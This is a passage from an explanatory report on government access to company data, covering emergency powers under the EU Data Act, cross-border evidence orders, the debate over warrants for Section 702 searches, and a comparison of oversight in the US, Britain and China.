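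The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives public bodies a much more limited power. In a public emergency, such as a flood or an epidemic, they can demand data that they cannot get in time by other means, including personal data if anonymous data would not be enough. For example, a flood agency could ask a phone company where people had gathered. The company has five working days to object. Officials must delete the data once they no longer need it. They may not use this power to investigate crimes or collect taxes, so the police could not use the Act to find out who had attended a rally. The main risk is that a government declares emergencies too readily.

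European police have separate powers. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order a company in another to hand over evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve an order for messages or for most records of who contacted whom, but a prosecutor can approve one for a subscriber's name.

### What governments gain from access

Police and intelligence agencies have a good case for some access. The robbery in *Chatrie* had gone unsolved for weeks before police turned to Google. The European Commission estimated in 2018 that electronic evidence was relevant in about 85% of criminal investigations. The US government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

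These figures show how often officials use the data, not how often they would have failed without it or whether they needed to search without a warrant. The briefing figure covers the whole programme, whose targets are foreigners abroad, while the dispute in Congress is about searches for Americans. If the FBI had needed a warrant for each of its 7,413 searches in 2025, it would have made about 20 applications a day. That would be a real burden, especially early in an investigation, when agents may not yet have enough evidence to satisfy a judge. But Congress could allow exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent to a search.

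Governments can also cite the FBI's cut in searches, of more than 90% in two years, as proof that safeguards work without closing a useful programme. That argument is reasonable, but it also supports the critics, because if the cut did little harm to security, most of the earlier searches were probably unnecessary.

### Comparison with China

Democracies differ from China most when police need a warrant, and least when an agency buys data.

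| | Approval from outside the agency | Can the company refuse? | Public reporting | Remedy for the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warrant | A judge, for each case | It can go to court | Many companies publish counts | A court may exclude the evidence |
| Section 702 | A secret court, once a year for the whole programme | It can go to the secret court | The government publishes totals | Very limited, since few people find out |
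| US data purchase | None | It can decline to sell | Very little | Almost none |
| British order to change a product | A judicial commissioner | It can appeal, but must keep the order secret | The company may not confirm the order | A special tribunal |
| Chinese police or state security request | None | It risks a fine | Hardly any | A complaint to other officials |

The right to challenge a demand can be of little use when the case is secret. Yahoo fought an order under the law that preceded Section 702, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008 and could not tell its users about the case until 2014. People who suspect that an agency has collected their messages can also struggle to challenge the collection in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought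 it could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications.

Even so, Americans can change a surveillance programme after someone exposes it, without the permission of the agency that runs it. After Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection of phone records, an appeals court ruled it unlawful and Congress ended it in 2015. The government had been collecting the records for about 14 years by then.
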